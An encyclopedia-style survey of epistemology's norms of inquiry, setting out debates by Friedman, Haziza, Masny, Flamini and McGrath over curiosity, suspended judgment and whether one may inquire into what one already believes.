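# Norms of inquiry, curiosity and suspended judgment, and whether a system with only accurate beliefs can inquire

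## Beliefs, questions and two sets of rules

Norms of inquiry are rules about which questions to take up, how to pursue them and when to stop. Since about 2013, a growing number of epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and reasonable belief, have written about inquiry and the states of mind that go with it, such as curiosity, wondering and suspended judgment (neutrality about a question one has considered). Much of their debate is about how these norms relate to the older and better-known rules about what to believe.

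Inquiry in this sense ranges from research programmes to looking for one's keys, and lost keys are a common example in the literature, for instance in Haziza's survey *Norms of Inquiry* (2023). Suppose that Nora is about to leave the house and cannot find her keys. They could be in the desk drawer, in her backpack or on the kitchen counter. She remembers sitting at the desk last night, so the drawer seems most likely. If asked for probabilities before she starts looking, she would give the drawer 0.5, the backpack 0.3 and the counter 0.2.

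Nora's situation has four parts that are easy to confuse. She has a question, which is where her keys are. The question has possible answers, one for each place the keys could be. She has a degree of confidence in each answer. And she is looking for the keys, which takes time and which she can do well or badly. Any of these can change while the others stay the same. A text message from her flatmate might change her confidence in the answers but not the question. Or Nora might decide that the errand can wait, stop looking and make tea, without changing her question or her confidence in the answers.

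### Questions and their answers

Philosophers of language commonly treat a question as a set of rival answers, each of which is a proposition, a claim that is either true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Questions*, by Charles Cross and Floris Roelofsen, traces one version to Charles Hamblin, who in 1973 described a question as setting up a choice among propositions. Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof made the idea stricter in 1984. On their account, a question divides all the ways the world could be into cells, with each possible world in exactly one cell. Each cell is an answer, so the answers exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Nora's question divides the possibilities into worlds where the keys are in the drawer, worlds where they are in the backpack and worlds where they are on the counter.

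A complete answer settles the question by picking out one cell and ruling out the rest. "The keys are in the drawer" is a complete answer even if it is false. Haziza counts as a partial answer any proposition that rules out at least one complete answer, or that supports some of them over others. "They are either in the drawer or in the backpack" qualifies because it rules out the counter. "I heard something jingle when I put the backpack down" rules out nothing, but it also qualifies because it supports the backpack answer over the others.

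Some questions do not divide the possibilities into separate cells. On one natural reading of "If Ann comes, will Bill come too?", the answers "if she comes, he will" and "if she comes, he won't" overlap, because both are true in every world where Ann stays at home. Theorists also disagree about what counts as an answer. Most would accept "Jimmy Carter was the President of the USA in 1978" as the correct answer to the question of who was President that year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Braun also counts "someone over three inches tall was" as an answer. Dividing the possibilities into cells is still adequate for an everyday question about where something is.

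A question has presuppositions, which are claims that must be true for it to have a true answer. Nora's question presupposes that her keys are in one of three places. If she left them hanging in the front door, all three answers are false, and she needs what linguists call a corrective answer, that the keys are in none of those places. She could have guarded against this by adding a fourth cell, "somewhere else", and giving it a little of her confidence. Her numbers already added up to 1 without it, so the fault was in how she framed the question.

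### Belief and credence

To believe that the keys are in the drawer is to take it as true. Nora does not believe that yet. She has a credence of 0.5, where credence is a degree of confidence from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone can have a very high credence in an answer and still treat the question as open. People with lottery tickets, for example, are nearly sure that they have lost, but they check anyway. For this reason some philosophers, including Jane Friedman of New York University, think that belief settles a question in a way that confidence alone does not. Philosophers disagree about how belief and credence are related, and their disagreement affects the debate over whether one may inquire into what one already believes.

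Credences in answers that exclude each other and cover every case should sum to 1, and the credence in "drawer or backpack" should be the sum of the credences in each, here 0.8. New evidence also changes credences in a regular way. If Nora searches the drawer thoroughly and finds no keys, her credence in the drawer falls to 0. The other two credences keep their proportions and rise until they sum to 1, so the backpack goes to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6 and the counter to 0.2 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.4.

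Wondering differs from both belief and credence, and the difference shows in grammar. Nora can believe that the keys are in the drawer, but she can't wonder that they are. She can wonder where they are, or whether they are in the drawer. "Inquire" works the same way, since one can inquire who ate the last doughnut but not that John ate it. "Know" and "remember" can take either a "that" clause or a question.

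### Rules for believing and rules for inquiring

A norm, in this literature, is a rule about what one ought to do or may do, rather than a description of what people usually do. A norm of belief is a rule about what to believe, or how strongly, given one's evidence. The most familiar is that belief should fit the evidence. In Haziza's strong formulation, one ought to believe whatever one's evidence supports, while a weaker formulation only permits this. Other norms of belief concern coherence. One ought not to believe both a claim and its denial, and one's credences ought to respect the arithmetic above. All these norms apply to Nora whether or not she is trying to find anything out. If she sees through the window that it is raining, they bear on what she should believe about the weather, even though she never asked about it.

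Much of the literature calls such rules "epistemic norms", but the plainer name is safer because philosophers dispute whether the rules for inquiring are also epistemic.

A norm of inquiry is a rule about what to ask, how to pursue it and when to stop. Christopher Willard-Kyle has proposed that one ought to inquire into a question only if one knows that it has a true answer. For example, something is wrong with asking who ate the cake when, for all one knows, it is still in the fridge. The proposal looks strict, because a doctor who asks what single illness explains a patient's symptoms may not know that any single illness does. A defender can reply that the doctor should first ask whether one illness explains them all, which is a different question and does have a true answer.

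Haziza describes a companion rule named after Plato's *Meno*, in which Meno challenges Socrates to explain how anyone can look for something without already knowing what it is. Under this rule, one ought to inquire only if one could recognise a correct answer. Haziza's example is Ben, who tries to work out on his own which numbers are the prime factors of 105 but cannot multiply. Ben may know that the question has an answer, but he would not recognise 3, 5 and 7 as correct if he came across them. Haziza finds the rule plausible but leaves open what counts as being able to recognise an answer.

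The basic norm for pursuing a question is an ordinary one about means and ends. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, says roughly that if one wants to figure something out, one ought to take the steps necessary for figuring it out. She also argues that this norm conflicts with familiar norms of belief. Many philosophers hold that one should stop inquiring once one knows the answer, though this is harder to defend given that people go back to check a door they know they locked.

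Even in a case as small as Nora's, two searches can both satisfy the norms of belief while one is better by the norms of inquiry. Suppose the drawer is upstairs and takes 60 seconds to reach and search, the backpack takes 20 seconds and a glance at the counter takes 5. If she searches from the most likely place to the least likely, she will need 71 seconds on average. If she reverses the order, starting with the counter and ending with the drawer, the average drops to 51. Her credences are the same in both cases, and neither search breaks a norm of belief. The second search is better because of how long each step takes and because Nora is in a hurry.

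Friedman draws the same distinction with a longer story in *Zetetic Epistemology* (2020). A woman walking along a waterfront wonders why so many boats have names beginning with "S.S.", but she is enjoying her walk and doesn't try to find out. A week later she wins a boat in a contest and has to name it, so she searches online and learns that the letters stand for "steam screw", a kind of steamship. She decides against the prefix because her boat is a canoe.

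Epistemologists usually ask whether this woman's evidence was good enough when she formed the belief, how certain she should have been, and whether she ended up with knowledge. Friedman adds questions that they ask much less often, such as whether it was all right for her to put the question aside on the walk, what the best way to find out was, and whether she had to use it or could have used a worse one. Friedman places all of these on a timeline with three marked points: when a question first occurs to someone, when she starts working on it, and when she settles it. The familiar norms of belief mostly concern the last point. Everything else that can go well or badly comes earlier, including the questions that never occur to anyone and the ones that people drop out of boredom.

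### How belief came first

The neglect is odd, because philosophers have long been interested in inquiry. Falbo's *The Zetetic*, a survey written for the *Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, traces this interest back past the *Meno* to Parmenides. It gives a large place to the Pyrrhonian sceptics, whom Sextus Empiricus portrayed as suspending judgment on everything and inquiring without end. More recently, Charles Peirce, John Dewey and Jaakko Hintikka built theories of inquiry. Yet the philosopher Christopher Hookway wrote in 2006 that epistemologists mostly took beliefs one at a time and asked whether they were justified or amounted to knowledge. He called this the "doxastic paradigm", from the Greek for belief, and argued for studying how to be good at inquiry instead. David Thorstad wrote in 2022 that the received view until recently was that there are no epistemic norms of inquiry,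 a view he defends.

Thomas Kelly clearly stated the reason for this view in 2003. A man hears a strange noise behind him, turns round to find out what made it, and sees a cat. Turning round was sensible because he wanted to know, just as setting an alarm is sensible for someone who wants to catch a train. Once he sees the cat, though, he has reason to believe that it made the noise, whatever his goals are. If epistemology studies only reasons that don't depend on goals, then turning round to look falls outside it and belongs to the theory of practical action.

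Friedman doubts that the line is so sharp. Sometimes evidence arrives without any effort, as when thunder booms or the smell of coffee drifts in. But someone who wants to know whether Jess is at work today will walk downstairs and knock on Jess's door, which is a small experiment. Friedman cites the nineteenth-century astronomer John Herschel, who thought that observation and experiment differ in degree rather than kind and suggested calling them passive and active observation. If they are that close, it seems arbitrary to judge how a person handles the evidence that comes to her but not how she seeks it out. This doesn't refute Kelly, since two activities can differ only in degree and still answer to different standards, but it does put some pressure on anyone who wants to leave inquiry out.

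Friedman called what had been missing "zetetic". The Greek verb *zētein* means to seek or inquire after, and the adjective *zētētikos* means disposed to inquire. Kant had already used a Latin form, *zeteticus*, for the Pyrrhonian sceptic. Friedman adopted the word at Harvey Lederman's suggestion and used it in a slightly different sense, "related to inquiry". A zetetic norm is a norm of inquiry, and zetetic epistemology covers the whole course of an inquiry, from initial curiosity to the answer.

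### Belief without wondering

Many beliefs don't come from inquiry. Falbo imagines a sleeping man who is woken by a loud bang and immediately believes that there was a loud noise, though he wasn't trying to find anything out. People can evidently form beliefs like this, and even gain knowledge, without wondering about anything, but it is less clear whether they can inquire without wondering.

Suppose a being's credences are always as close to 1 for truths and 0 for falsehoods as its evidence allows. (If its credences were perfect on every subject, no question would be open for it.) Given what Nora remembers, it assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the three places the keys might be. When it learns that the drawer is empty, it moves to 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two. It satisfies every norm of belief, but it has never wondered where the keys are, or about anything else.

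Some definitions of inquiry directly imply an answer to whether a being that always believed accurately but never wondered could inquire. Haziza takes inquiry to be the pursuit of an answer, which requires both an attitude, such as curiosity or an intention to find out, and some action that results from it. Someone who opens the fridge only to exercise their arm is not inquiring into what is inside. By that standard, the being does not inquire. Christoph Kelp, as Falbo reports, allows that even a perceptual belief that forms automatically can result from inquiry. Falbo objects that this conflicts with the ordinary idea of inquiry as something people do on purpose. A definition that one side rejects will not settle the question. The question also matters in practice, because one recent proposal for safe artificial intelligence, Scientist AI, is for a system that would predict and explain without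 wanting anything.

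## Curiosity, wondering and suspended judgment as attitudes to questions, from 2010

Friedman (2013), in *Question-Directed Attitudes*, argued that some attitudes have questions as their contents, where the content of an attitude is what it is about. She based this claim on the fact that "wonder" takes a question and never a "that" clause. She discussed inquiry, investigation, wondering, curiosity and suspended judgment, and didn't mean the list to be complete. Many philosophers of mind are propositionalists, who hold that the content of every such attitude is a proposition. If Friedman is right, they are wrong about some very common states of mind.

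### What the grammar shows

We can say "Alice is suspending judgment about whether it will rain" but not "Alice is suspending judgment that it will rain", and "agnostic" works the same way. Both expressions also combine with every other kind of question, such as who went to the party, why grass is green or how a hacker got into a bank's computers. Friedman takes these reports at face value. If they relate a person to a question, the person's attitude is probably about that question.

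She grants that grammar alone doesn't settle this. A propositionalist can reply that questions have possible answers, and answers are propositions. Perhaps someone who suspends judgment about whether mushrooms grow on trees simply has an attitude to two propositions, that they do and that they don't. This works well enough for yes-or-no questions. But in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, her side of a debate with the philosopher Matthew McGrath, Friedman (2024) considers questions like "What is the earth's core made of?", which has a possible answer for every substance. Someone who has never heard of sulfur can't entertain the answer that the core is made of sulfur, but can still wonder what the core is made of. The question gives them only the pattern "the core is made of x", which isn't a proposition because x is left unspecified.

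This is a good argument against replacing the question with a list of its answers, but a weaker one against putting the question inside a larger proposition. "I know what the earth's core is made of" expresses a proposition, and a person can want it to be true without having heard of sulfur. Philosophers who think curiosity is a desire take the second approach.

Friedman calls attitudes that resemble asking a question, such as wondering, "interrogative attitudes". People normally ask because they lack the answer and want it, and it is strange to ask or wonder when one already knows. Understanding a question also has a question as its content, but it is not an interrogative attitude, because a person can understand the question of what time the lecture starts while knowing that it starts at noon, or while not caring.

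Interrogative attitudes also have a goal. Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, compares a detective with a trash collector who picks up exactly the same items at a crime scene. Only the detective is inquiring into who committed the crime, because only the detective is trying to find out. Friedman says that a person in this state has the question on her "research agenda", the set of questions she wants to answer. She reaches the goal when she knows the answer. Until then she will be at least slightly alert to information that bears on the question, though she may do nothing to find the answer. Most people are curious about far more questions than they are looking into. Nora, for example, can stay curious about her keys while she makes tea.

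Alertness to information is not enough. The being described earlier, whose credences always fit its evidence but which never wonders, would respond to a jingle from the backpack as promptly as Nora does, and it would respond just as promptly to evidence about anything else. If Nora has something this being lacks, it must be the goal.

### Curiosity as a desire to know

Aristotle wrote that all human beings by nature desire to know, and on the simplest account, curiosity is this desire. Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, defends a version of this account against Friedman and against Peter Carruthers, who argued in 2018 that curiosity is a basic attitude to questions.

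Haziza's case has two parts. The first is that curiosity behaves like a desire. It moves people to act, it can be strong or weak, a sense of lacking something usually sets it off, and it can end in frustration or in satisfaction, which is pleasant. Anger also moves people to act and varies in strength, but there is no such thing as satisfying one's anger in the way one satisfies a wish. (That seems too quick, since people do talk of satisfying their anger by getting even, but the rest of the comparison doesn't depend on it.)

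The second part is that only knowledge satisfies curiosity. Someone who believes that her lottery ticket lost can sensibly say that she doesn't know yet and is still curious. Her belief may be true and well supported, so such a belief isn't enough to satisfy curiosity. Once she knows the result, it makes no sense for her to say, "I know whether I won, but I'm curious whether I won."

The simple account has counterexamples in both directions. Haziza needs to know whether the nearest pharmacy is open, because he has to refill a prescription, but he isn't curious about it. Someone might want to know how many stairs a building has only because there is a cash prize for finding out. People can also want to keep knowledge they already have, as they might want to keep a job, without being curious. In the other direction, Friedman imagines a box whose contents will kill anyone who learns what they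 are. Someone told about it might be very curious about what is inside and still not want to know.

Haziza repairs the account by proposing that someone is curious about a question if and only if she has an intrinsic desire to come to know it, which other desires may outweigh. The desire is intrinsic in that she wants the knowledge for its own sake, which resolves the pharmacy and stairs cases. It must also be a desire to come to know, so wanting to keep knowledge she already has doesn't qualify. Other desires can outweigh curiosity in the same way that a person on a diet may say "I don't want any chocolate" while wanting some, because she wants even more to avoid the calories. The person with the box wants to know what is in it but has a stronger desire to stay alive. Haziza avoids saying "know the answer" because some questions have many good answers. A person who is curious where she can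 buy an Italian newspaper doesn't need a list of every shop in the world that sells one.

Dennis Whitcomb proposed in 2010 that curiosity is, roughly, a desire that has a question as its content and that only knowledge satisfies. Haziza objects that a question alone would not specify what the person wants. Ann may want to know what Bob is doing, or she may want to see what he is doing. If the content of each desire is just the question "What is Bob doing?", the two desires have the same content, even though hearing the answer from a friend would satisfy only the first.

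Haziza's own new evidence comes from the construction "curious to", which earlier writers on curiosity had overlooked. It would be incoherent to say that Ann is curious to see her brother's new apartment but has no desire to see it. "I'm curious to ask Ann for a ride home" sounds odd until one learns that the speaker wants to find out how Ann will react. He concludes that being curious to do something is wanting to do it in order to know something. Suppose Ann is curious to see Bob's new painting and goes to see it. A few days later she wants to see it again because she enjoyed it, but she is no longer curious to, because she already knows what it looks like. Nor can anyone be curious to guess who won, since guessing is not a way of knowing.

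These examples show that curiosity and a desire to know go together very reliably, but they don't quite establish Haziza's stronger conclusion that the two are the same thing. Friedman could say that opening a question normally produces a desire to know its answer, which would also explain why it is incoherent to admit to one and deny the other. Haziza allows that she might be able to explain some of these sentences, though he thinks the "curious to" cases will be difficult for her.

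### Curious animals

The main argument against the desire-to-know view is about animals and small children. A desire to know is a desire about one's own state of mind, so a creature apparently has to be able to represent its own knowledge to have such a desire. Friedman argued in 2013 that very simple creatures can be curious without this ability. Carruthers points to an animal that comes across something unusual, moves closer, sniffs it and walks round to look at the other side. We would call a person who did this curious. An attitude aimed directly at the question "What is that?" would explain the behaviour without requiring the animal to think about its own knowledge.

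Haziza replies that the evidence supports both descriptions equally. We would also say that a person who behaved like this wanted to know what the thing was, and people say that a cat wants to look out of the window, which is a desire about what the cat sees. If everyday descriptions are good evidence that animals are curious, they are also good evidence that animals have these desires. He adds that Carruthers accepts that curious animals can detect when they don't know something and respond appropriately. Haziza thinks this is enough for a desire, because a creature that can tell whether a condition holds, and reliably acts to bring it about when it doesn't, can want it to hold even if it has no concept of it.

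Experiments also provide evidence that some simple creatures keep track of what others believe. Masny (2018), in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, cites a 2005 study in which 15-month-old infants looked longer when a person who should have had a false belief about an object's location searched where it really was. Earlier work had suggested that children can't represent beliefs until about four and a half. Later studies reported comparable abilities in seven-month-olds, ravens and chimpanzees. These studies all concern the minds of others, and Masny accepts that the relevant question is whether a creature can represent its own mind. So the studies make it less safe to assume that animals can't want to know things, but they don't show that animals do.

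Friedman and Haziza agree that curiosity relates a person to a question and has something to do with getting the answer. They disagree about whether that relation can be defined in terms of wanting and knowing. Haziza's argument about animals narrows this disagreement, because his "desire to know" no longer requires the concept of knowledge, or much thought about oneself. On either view, a being with accurate credences and no desires is not curious, which Haziza would explain by its lack of a desire and Friedman by its lack of open questions.

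### Suspended judgment and having no opinion

Epistemologists traditionally recognise three stances towards a claim: believing it, disbelieving it and suspending judgment. Suspending judgment is more than the absence of the other two, since rocks and numbers, as Ralph Wedgwood remarked in 2002, also neither believe nor disbelieve anything. People are in a similar position about questions they have never considered. A woman who has never heard of sulfur neither believes nor disbelieves that there is sulfur in the earth's core, but she hasn't suspended judgment about it.

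Friedman (2013) argued in *Suspended Judgment* that considering a question and having no belief about it isn't enough for suspending judgment. Someone might start to think about a question and be interrupted straight away. She has considered it and has no belief about it, but these two facts have little to do with each other, so it would be odd to say that she has suspended judgment. Friedman concluded that suspending judgment is an attitude in its own right, and later borrowed Scott Sturgeon's phrase "committed neutrality" for it. The interruption example has since caused some problems for her.

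If suspension is a separate attitude, there should be some point to having it. Poor evidence, the natural reason to suspend judgment, is a reason for not believing, and having no opinion is enough for that. It doesn't explain why anyone should also adopt an attitude of neutrality.

### Suspended judgment and confidence

Friedman's *Rational Agnosticism and Degrees of Belief*, also from 2013, rejects another way to explain suspended judgment without a special attitude. On this view, to suspend judgment about a claim is to have a middling credence in it, say between 1/3 and 2/3. Nora's credence of 0.5 that the keys are in the drawer would then count as suspended judgment about whether they are there. A simple calculation shows what is wrong with this view.

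Suppose Nora hears of ten villages she knows nothing about and considers whether each has a chess club. She gives each claim a credence of 0.5 and treats the ten as independent, so that learning about one village would tell her nothing about the others. Her credence that all ten have a chess club must then be 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.001. But she has no information about any of the villages, so if she may be neutral about each one, it seems she may also be neutral about whether they all have a club. On the middling view she can't be, because 0.001 is far outside the interval and counts as disbelief. She would also have to believe that at least one village lacks a chess club, since her credence in that is about 0.999.

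Widening the interval helps only up to a point. With twenty villages her credence falls below one in a million, and with enough villages it falls below any limit greater than zero.

The calculation is beyond dispute, but someone might reject the judgment about Nora and say that, because it is very improbable that all ten villages have a chess club, she should disbelieve it. That depends on whether a very low probability is enough for disbelief, and people who check their lottery tickets seem to think it isn't. Anyone who is happy to say "I believe I've lost" before the draw will probably not be persuaded by the village example.

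A defender of credences can also give up the interval and say that belief is credence 1, disbelief is credence 0 and everything between them is suspended judgment. This gives the right result for the villages. Friedman argues against it using cases with infinitely many rival answers and no evidence to favour any of them. If the answers form an endless list and each gets the same credence, that credence has to be 0, because any positive number added to itself often enough exceeds 1. So in these cases, she says, one must have credence 0 in a given answer, but surely one may still suspend judgment about whether it is true, since there is no evidence either way. Del Rio (2022) replies in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* that her argument mixes two notions of rationality and two kinds of missing evidence, and that once one separates them, the argument is either invalid or needs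 implausible premises.

The case against the middling view is stronger than the case against credence accounts in general, and Friedman doesn't try to rule out the others in her 2017 paper. If suspending judgment were just having an intermediate credence, the being with accurate credences would always be suspending judgment about almost everything, without ever having taken up a question. If Friedman is right, its credence of 0.5 about the drawer doesn't settle whether it has suspended judgment.

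### Suspending in order to inquire

Friedman's own answer to why anyone should suspend judgment is that it is part of inquiring. In 2017 she defended the claim that a person is suspending judgment about a question if and only if they are inquiring into it. By inquiring she means being in an inquiring state of mind, with the question on one's research agenda. The claim would be very implausible if inquiring required active investigation, such as talking to witnesses. She finds an early form of the idea in Sextus Empiricus's sceptics and in Descartes, who began his inquiry into the foundations of knowledge by suspending judgment about everything he meant to examine.

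The claim has two parts, and one can accept either without the other. Friedman argues that anyone who inquires is suspending judgment. Suppose that Nora knows that her keys are in her tennis bag but has forgotten, and she spends twenty minutes wondering where they are. This is possible, but Friedman holds that one ought not to wonder about a question whose answer one knows. She explains the conflict by saying that wondering includes suspending judgment. Knowing where the keys are includes believing that they are in the bag, so Nora both believes an answer and suspends judgment about the question, which is a familiar kind of muddle, much like holding two contradictory beliefs.

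Friedman gives several smaller arguments that anyone who suspends judgment is inquiring, though she regards none as decisive. One is about questions that rest on a mistake. If you know that Thomas Jefferson never owned a Ferrari, it makes no sense to be curious about what colour his Ferrari was, or to suspend judgment about it. Suspension and inquiry become inappropriate together, as one would expect if suspending judgment put the question on one's agenda. Another argument concerns the word "suspend". Officials suspend a match when they plan to resume it later, and otherwise they cancel it. So someone who suspends judgment presumably still means to judge later. Friedman also suggests that people find it unpleasant to face a question they can't answer, so when suspending judgment makes them aware of a particular gap in what they know, they will usually want to fill it.

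### Does inquiring require suspended judgment?

Masny doubts that a third attitude is needed to explain why wondering conflicts with knowing. It is unreasonable for someone who knows that the marathon world record is over two hours to intend to run one in under an hour, and nobody thinks that a further attitude within the intention explains why. Perhaps wondering conflicts with knowing just as directly. Friedman also counts suspended judgment as an interrogative attitude, so if an interrogative attitude needs something else to explain its conflict with knowledge, suspended judgment should too.

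He also thinks that the argument would prove too much. Curiosity also conflicts with knowledge, so the same reasoning would imply that every inquirer is curious. Masny offers a counterexample. Adam has been a police detective for thirty years and is mildly depressed. His superiors give him a bicycle theft case, and he collects evidence, interviews witnesses and thinks hard about how the clues fit together. He does this because he is honest and wants to do the job he is paid for, but he is not at all curious about who took the bicycle.

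Adam's case doesn't refute Friedman's claim about suspended judgment, since he may well be suspending judgment about who the thief is. She can also say that suspended judgment explains the conflict better than curiosity does, because it is the neutral stance that most directly rules out belief. But the case casts doubt on the idea that inquiry always involves curiosity, so a being that is never curious may still be able to inquire. Adam aims to find out who did it, and *Intentions and Inquiry* (2025) treats an intention of that kind, rather than curiosity or wonder, as central to inquiry.

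A direct counterexample to Friedman would be a person who inquires into a question without suspending judgment about it. Flamini (2024), in *On Interrogative Inquiries Without Suspended Judgement and Doxastic Neutrality*, examines other philosophers' examples and finds most of them inconclusive, though he thinks Friedman is wrong. In one, a surgeon knows from the patient's file that she has to remove the left kidney, and she asks a colleague to confirm it before the operation. Perhaps she is only seeking confirmation that it is the left kidney, not inquiring into whether it is. If the colleague asked whether she was still trying to work out which kidney it was, she could truthfully say no. Flamini says the same about Carla, who is fairly confident that she is due a tax refund and double-checks her return.

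In another example, a student knows when Marie Curie was born but panics during an open-book exam, can't recall the date and starts leafing through the textbook. She is inquiring, and in a sense she still believes the right answer. But that belief isn't guiding what she does at that moment, so a defender of Friedman can say that she has temporarily suspended judgment.

People who already favour one answer are harder to classify. Michele Palmira argued in 2020 that many inquiries have a middle stage, in which the inquirer has a hypothesis and works harder to check it than to check its rivals. She favours the hypothesis but doesn't yet believe it. Flamini replies that she can still say she doesn't know the answer and must suspend judgment until she has tested the hypothesis. She may even have ruled out some answers. After searching the drawer, Nora believes the keys aren't there but is still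 neutral between the backpack and the counter. Suspended judgment about a question therefore can't require neutrality about every possible answer, only about the ones that are left.

Flamini does accept one example, that of an atheist called Jana. She firmly believes that God does not exist, and so believes that she won't find a sound proof that God does. But she admits that she could be wrong and finds the subject thrilling, so she sets out to see whether she can find one. Whenever she comes across a new proof, she assumes that it contains an error and looks for it. She wants to see whether anything could overturn her atheism, not to strengthen it, since she thinks it needs no help. Her belief directs how she examines every proof, so it isn't dormant like the panicking student's. If someone asked her whether a sound proof exists, she would say that she believed not, and she would keep looking.

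This counterexample is better than the others, but Friedman could reply to it. She could say that the questions still open for Jana are narrower, such as where the error in the latest proof lies, and that Jana has no opinion about those until she finds the error. That seems right about much of what Jana does, but it doesn't explain why she does it. Friedman also holds that a person can believe an answer and suspend judgment about the question at the same time, as people sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. But that is supposed to be a confused state of mind, and Jana doesn't seem confused, since she knows what she believes and wants to test it.

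Wooram Lee has defended the view that someone who actively believes something rules out, from her own point of view, that it is false. This would exclude Jana's case, because she would lose her belief as soon as she took the possibility of a proof seriously. Flamini thinks this is too strict a requirement for belief. He can admit that a demon might be deceiving him about the whole world and still believe, in a way that guides what he does, that his skateboard is at home.

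### Does suspending judgment require inquiring?

The claim that everyone who suspends judgment is inquiring has met more resistance, as Friedman expected. The obvious objection is that people suspend judgment when they give up. A detective might follow every lead about how a thief escaped from a building and come to think that she will never find out. It seems right for her to suspend judgment but pointless to keep inquiring.

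Friedman answers that the detective can quite reasonably stay curious, and that this is all she means by an inquiring state of mind. In her own example, nobody will ever learn exactly how many times Henry VIII ate custard in 1512, but there is nothing wrong with being deeply curious about it.

Masny disagrees, because it is generally unreasonable to aim at what one believes is impossible. If suspending judgment involves aiming to judge, the detective shouldn't suspend judgment once she thinks the question is hopeless. Although Masny is a critic of Friedman, he accepts Friedman's idea that suspension looks forward to an answer, and he builds it into his own account. He holds that a person suspends judgment about a claim when she neither believes nor disbelieves it, she believes that this is so, and she intends to judge whether it is true. The first two conditions come from Sean Crawford. Masny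 adds the third because of cases like Ada's. Ada says she is suspending judgment about whether her flight will be delayed, and she keeps saying so after hearing an official announcement of an hour-long repair. Something is wrong with Ada's response, and if suspending judgment requires an intention to judge, that would explain what she is failing to do.

Masny's account has an awkward consequence for the strictest agnostics. *On the suspension of belief and disbelief* recounts that Thomas Huxley, who coined the word "agnostic", held that nobody could ever know whether God exists. On Masny's account, Huxley suspended judgment about the question only if he intended to settle it eventually, and that intention would have been unreasonable. On Friedman's account, he could reasonably have suspended judgment, provided that he still had some interest in the answer. On a simpler view, suspending judgment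 is just considered neutrality, expressed by saying "I can't say", so Huxley suspended judgment whether or not he was interested.

McGrath objects to that requirement of interest. Suppose you have to decide whether someone should lose their job. Your evidence is thin, and better evidence will arrive next week. You know that if you keep thinking about the question you will be tempted to judge too early, so you resolve not to take it up until the new evidence arrives, and you even make yourself stop being curious about it. McGrath thinks you are still suspending judgment. Losing your curiosity may be an effective way to hold off judging until the right time.

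In her 2024 reply, Friedman clarifies that she takes suspending judgment to be an attitude to a question that involves some interest in the answer, but doesn't claim that a person who suspends judgment must also be curious. She then distinguishes two ways of being neutral about a question. One can suspend judgment, or one can be in what she calls the "null state", in which one neither believes any answer nor suspends judgment. Most of us are in the null state about most questions. If a genie removed all your interest in whether the employee should go, Friedman would say that it had put you back in the null state. That is also what you should have wished for, since you were trying not to think about the question. If even a mild interest remains, her account allows that you are still suspending judgment.

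In support, she argues that keeping an attitude to a question takes effort, and it is hard to see why anyone would make that effort for a question that didn't interest them. Someone who merely wants to keep track of what she doesn't know can do it with ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that she doesn't know how many stairs the building has.

This makes the account difficult to refute. Whenever a critic describes someone who is neutral and has no interest in the answer, Friedman can say that the person has dropped the question. She admits that intuition won't decide such cases, because suspended judgment isn't a familiar enough part of everyday psychology. But in McGrath's case you have resolved not to judge until next week, and that resolution, which isn't part of the null state, may outlast your interest. Friedman answers that a decision not to judge isn't a continuing attitude to the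 question. McGrath could reasonably reply that such a decision is exactly what people mean by suspending judgment. Friedman had already allowed in 2017 that there may be more than one kind of suspension, in which case her account would describe only "active suspension".

McGrath's other example is the interrupted thinker, who begins to consider a question for the first time and suddenly faints. Surely she hadn't got far enough to suspend judgment. In 2013 Friedman had used cases like this to show that considering a question and having no belief about it are not enough for suspending judgment. But on her later view, everyone who wonders about a question is suspending judgment about it, so this person was doing so from the moment she began to wonder. Friedman now keeps the later view and says that the conclusion she drew in 2013 was wrong.

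To explain why the example seemed convincing, Friedman points to a short stage before inquiry begins. Faced with a question, people first make sure they understand it and search their memory for the answer. If Nora's flatmate asks where the spare key is, Nora may remember. If nothing comes to mind, she has to decide whether to try to find out, and Friedman thinks this is when a person suspends judgment and starts to wonder. Someone who faints while still searching her memory has done neither. McGrath puts suspended judgment later, once a person has thought about the question, found her evidence inadequate and decided to wait for more.

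## Whether one may inquire into what one already believes or knows, 2018–2024

Philosophers who disagree about suspended judgment can still agree that it is odd to wonder about something one knows. They usually express this as the ignorance norm. Christopher Willard-Kyle's wording in *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry* (2023) is that one ought to inquire into a question at a given time only if one does not know the complete answer at that time.

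Friedman (2019), in *Inquiry and Belief*, defends a stricter rule, that one ought not to inquire into a question, or have an interrogative attitude to it, while believing a complete answer to it. This forbids more than the ignorance norm does, because people believe many things they don't know. Whitcomb and Millson (2023) point out in *Inquiring Attitudes and Erotetic Logic* that by "ought not" she means roughly that the combination is irrational.

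Both rules restrict what a person may combine at one time. If Nora believes that her keys are in the drawer and also wonders where they are, she breaks Friedman's rule, but she can comply by giving up either the belief or the wondering. Philosophers call such a rule "wide-scope" because the "ought" covers the whole combination. Friedman's rule also applies only to beliefs that completely answer the question. Someone who believes that the person at the corner table is drinking tea may still ask who in the café is drinking tea, since that belief leaves out everyone else.

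### The case for the rules

The simplest argument against inquiring into what one already knows is that an interrogative attitude aims at an answer, so it has no purpose once one has the answer. Dennis Whitcomb compared inquiring after one knows to eating after one is nourished. Elise Woodard (2022) quotes and rejects this comparison in *Why Double-Check?*.

Friedman's main evidence is a set of stories about Inspector Morse, the fictional Oxford detective. In the first, someone has shot a doctor through her window, and Morse wonders who did it and investigates. In the second, Morse shot her himself. He visits the scene and questions witnesses to avoid suspicion, but he isn't wondering who did it. In the last, an old enemy has planted false memories in Morse's mind and false evidence in his flat, so Morse is wrongly convinced that he is the killer. Friedman finds it just as hard to describe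 this Morse as wondering who killed the doctor. He doesn't know the answer, so the difficulty must come from his belief.

In case the trouble comes from a wish not to get caught, Friedman adds a corrupt Morse who has learned the killer's name from gangster friends. He doesn't care who did it and would like to see the case properly solved, but he has to hide what he knows from his partner, so he too is only pretending to wonder.

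Friedman accepts that people do wonder about things they believe when the belief has slipped their mind, as with the forgotten keys in the tennis bag. But it is very hard to imagine someone wondering who the killer is while fully aware of believing that it is Morse. The same is true of holding contradictory beliefs, and she concludes that believing and wondering are incoherent in the same way.

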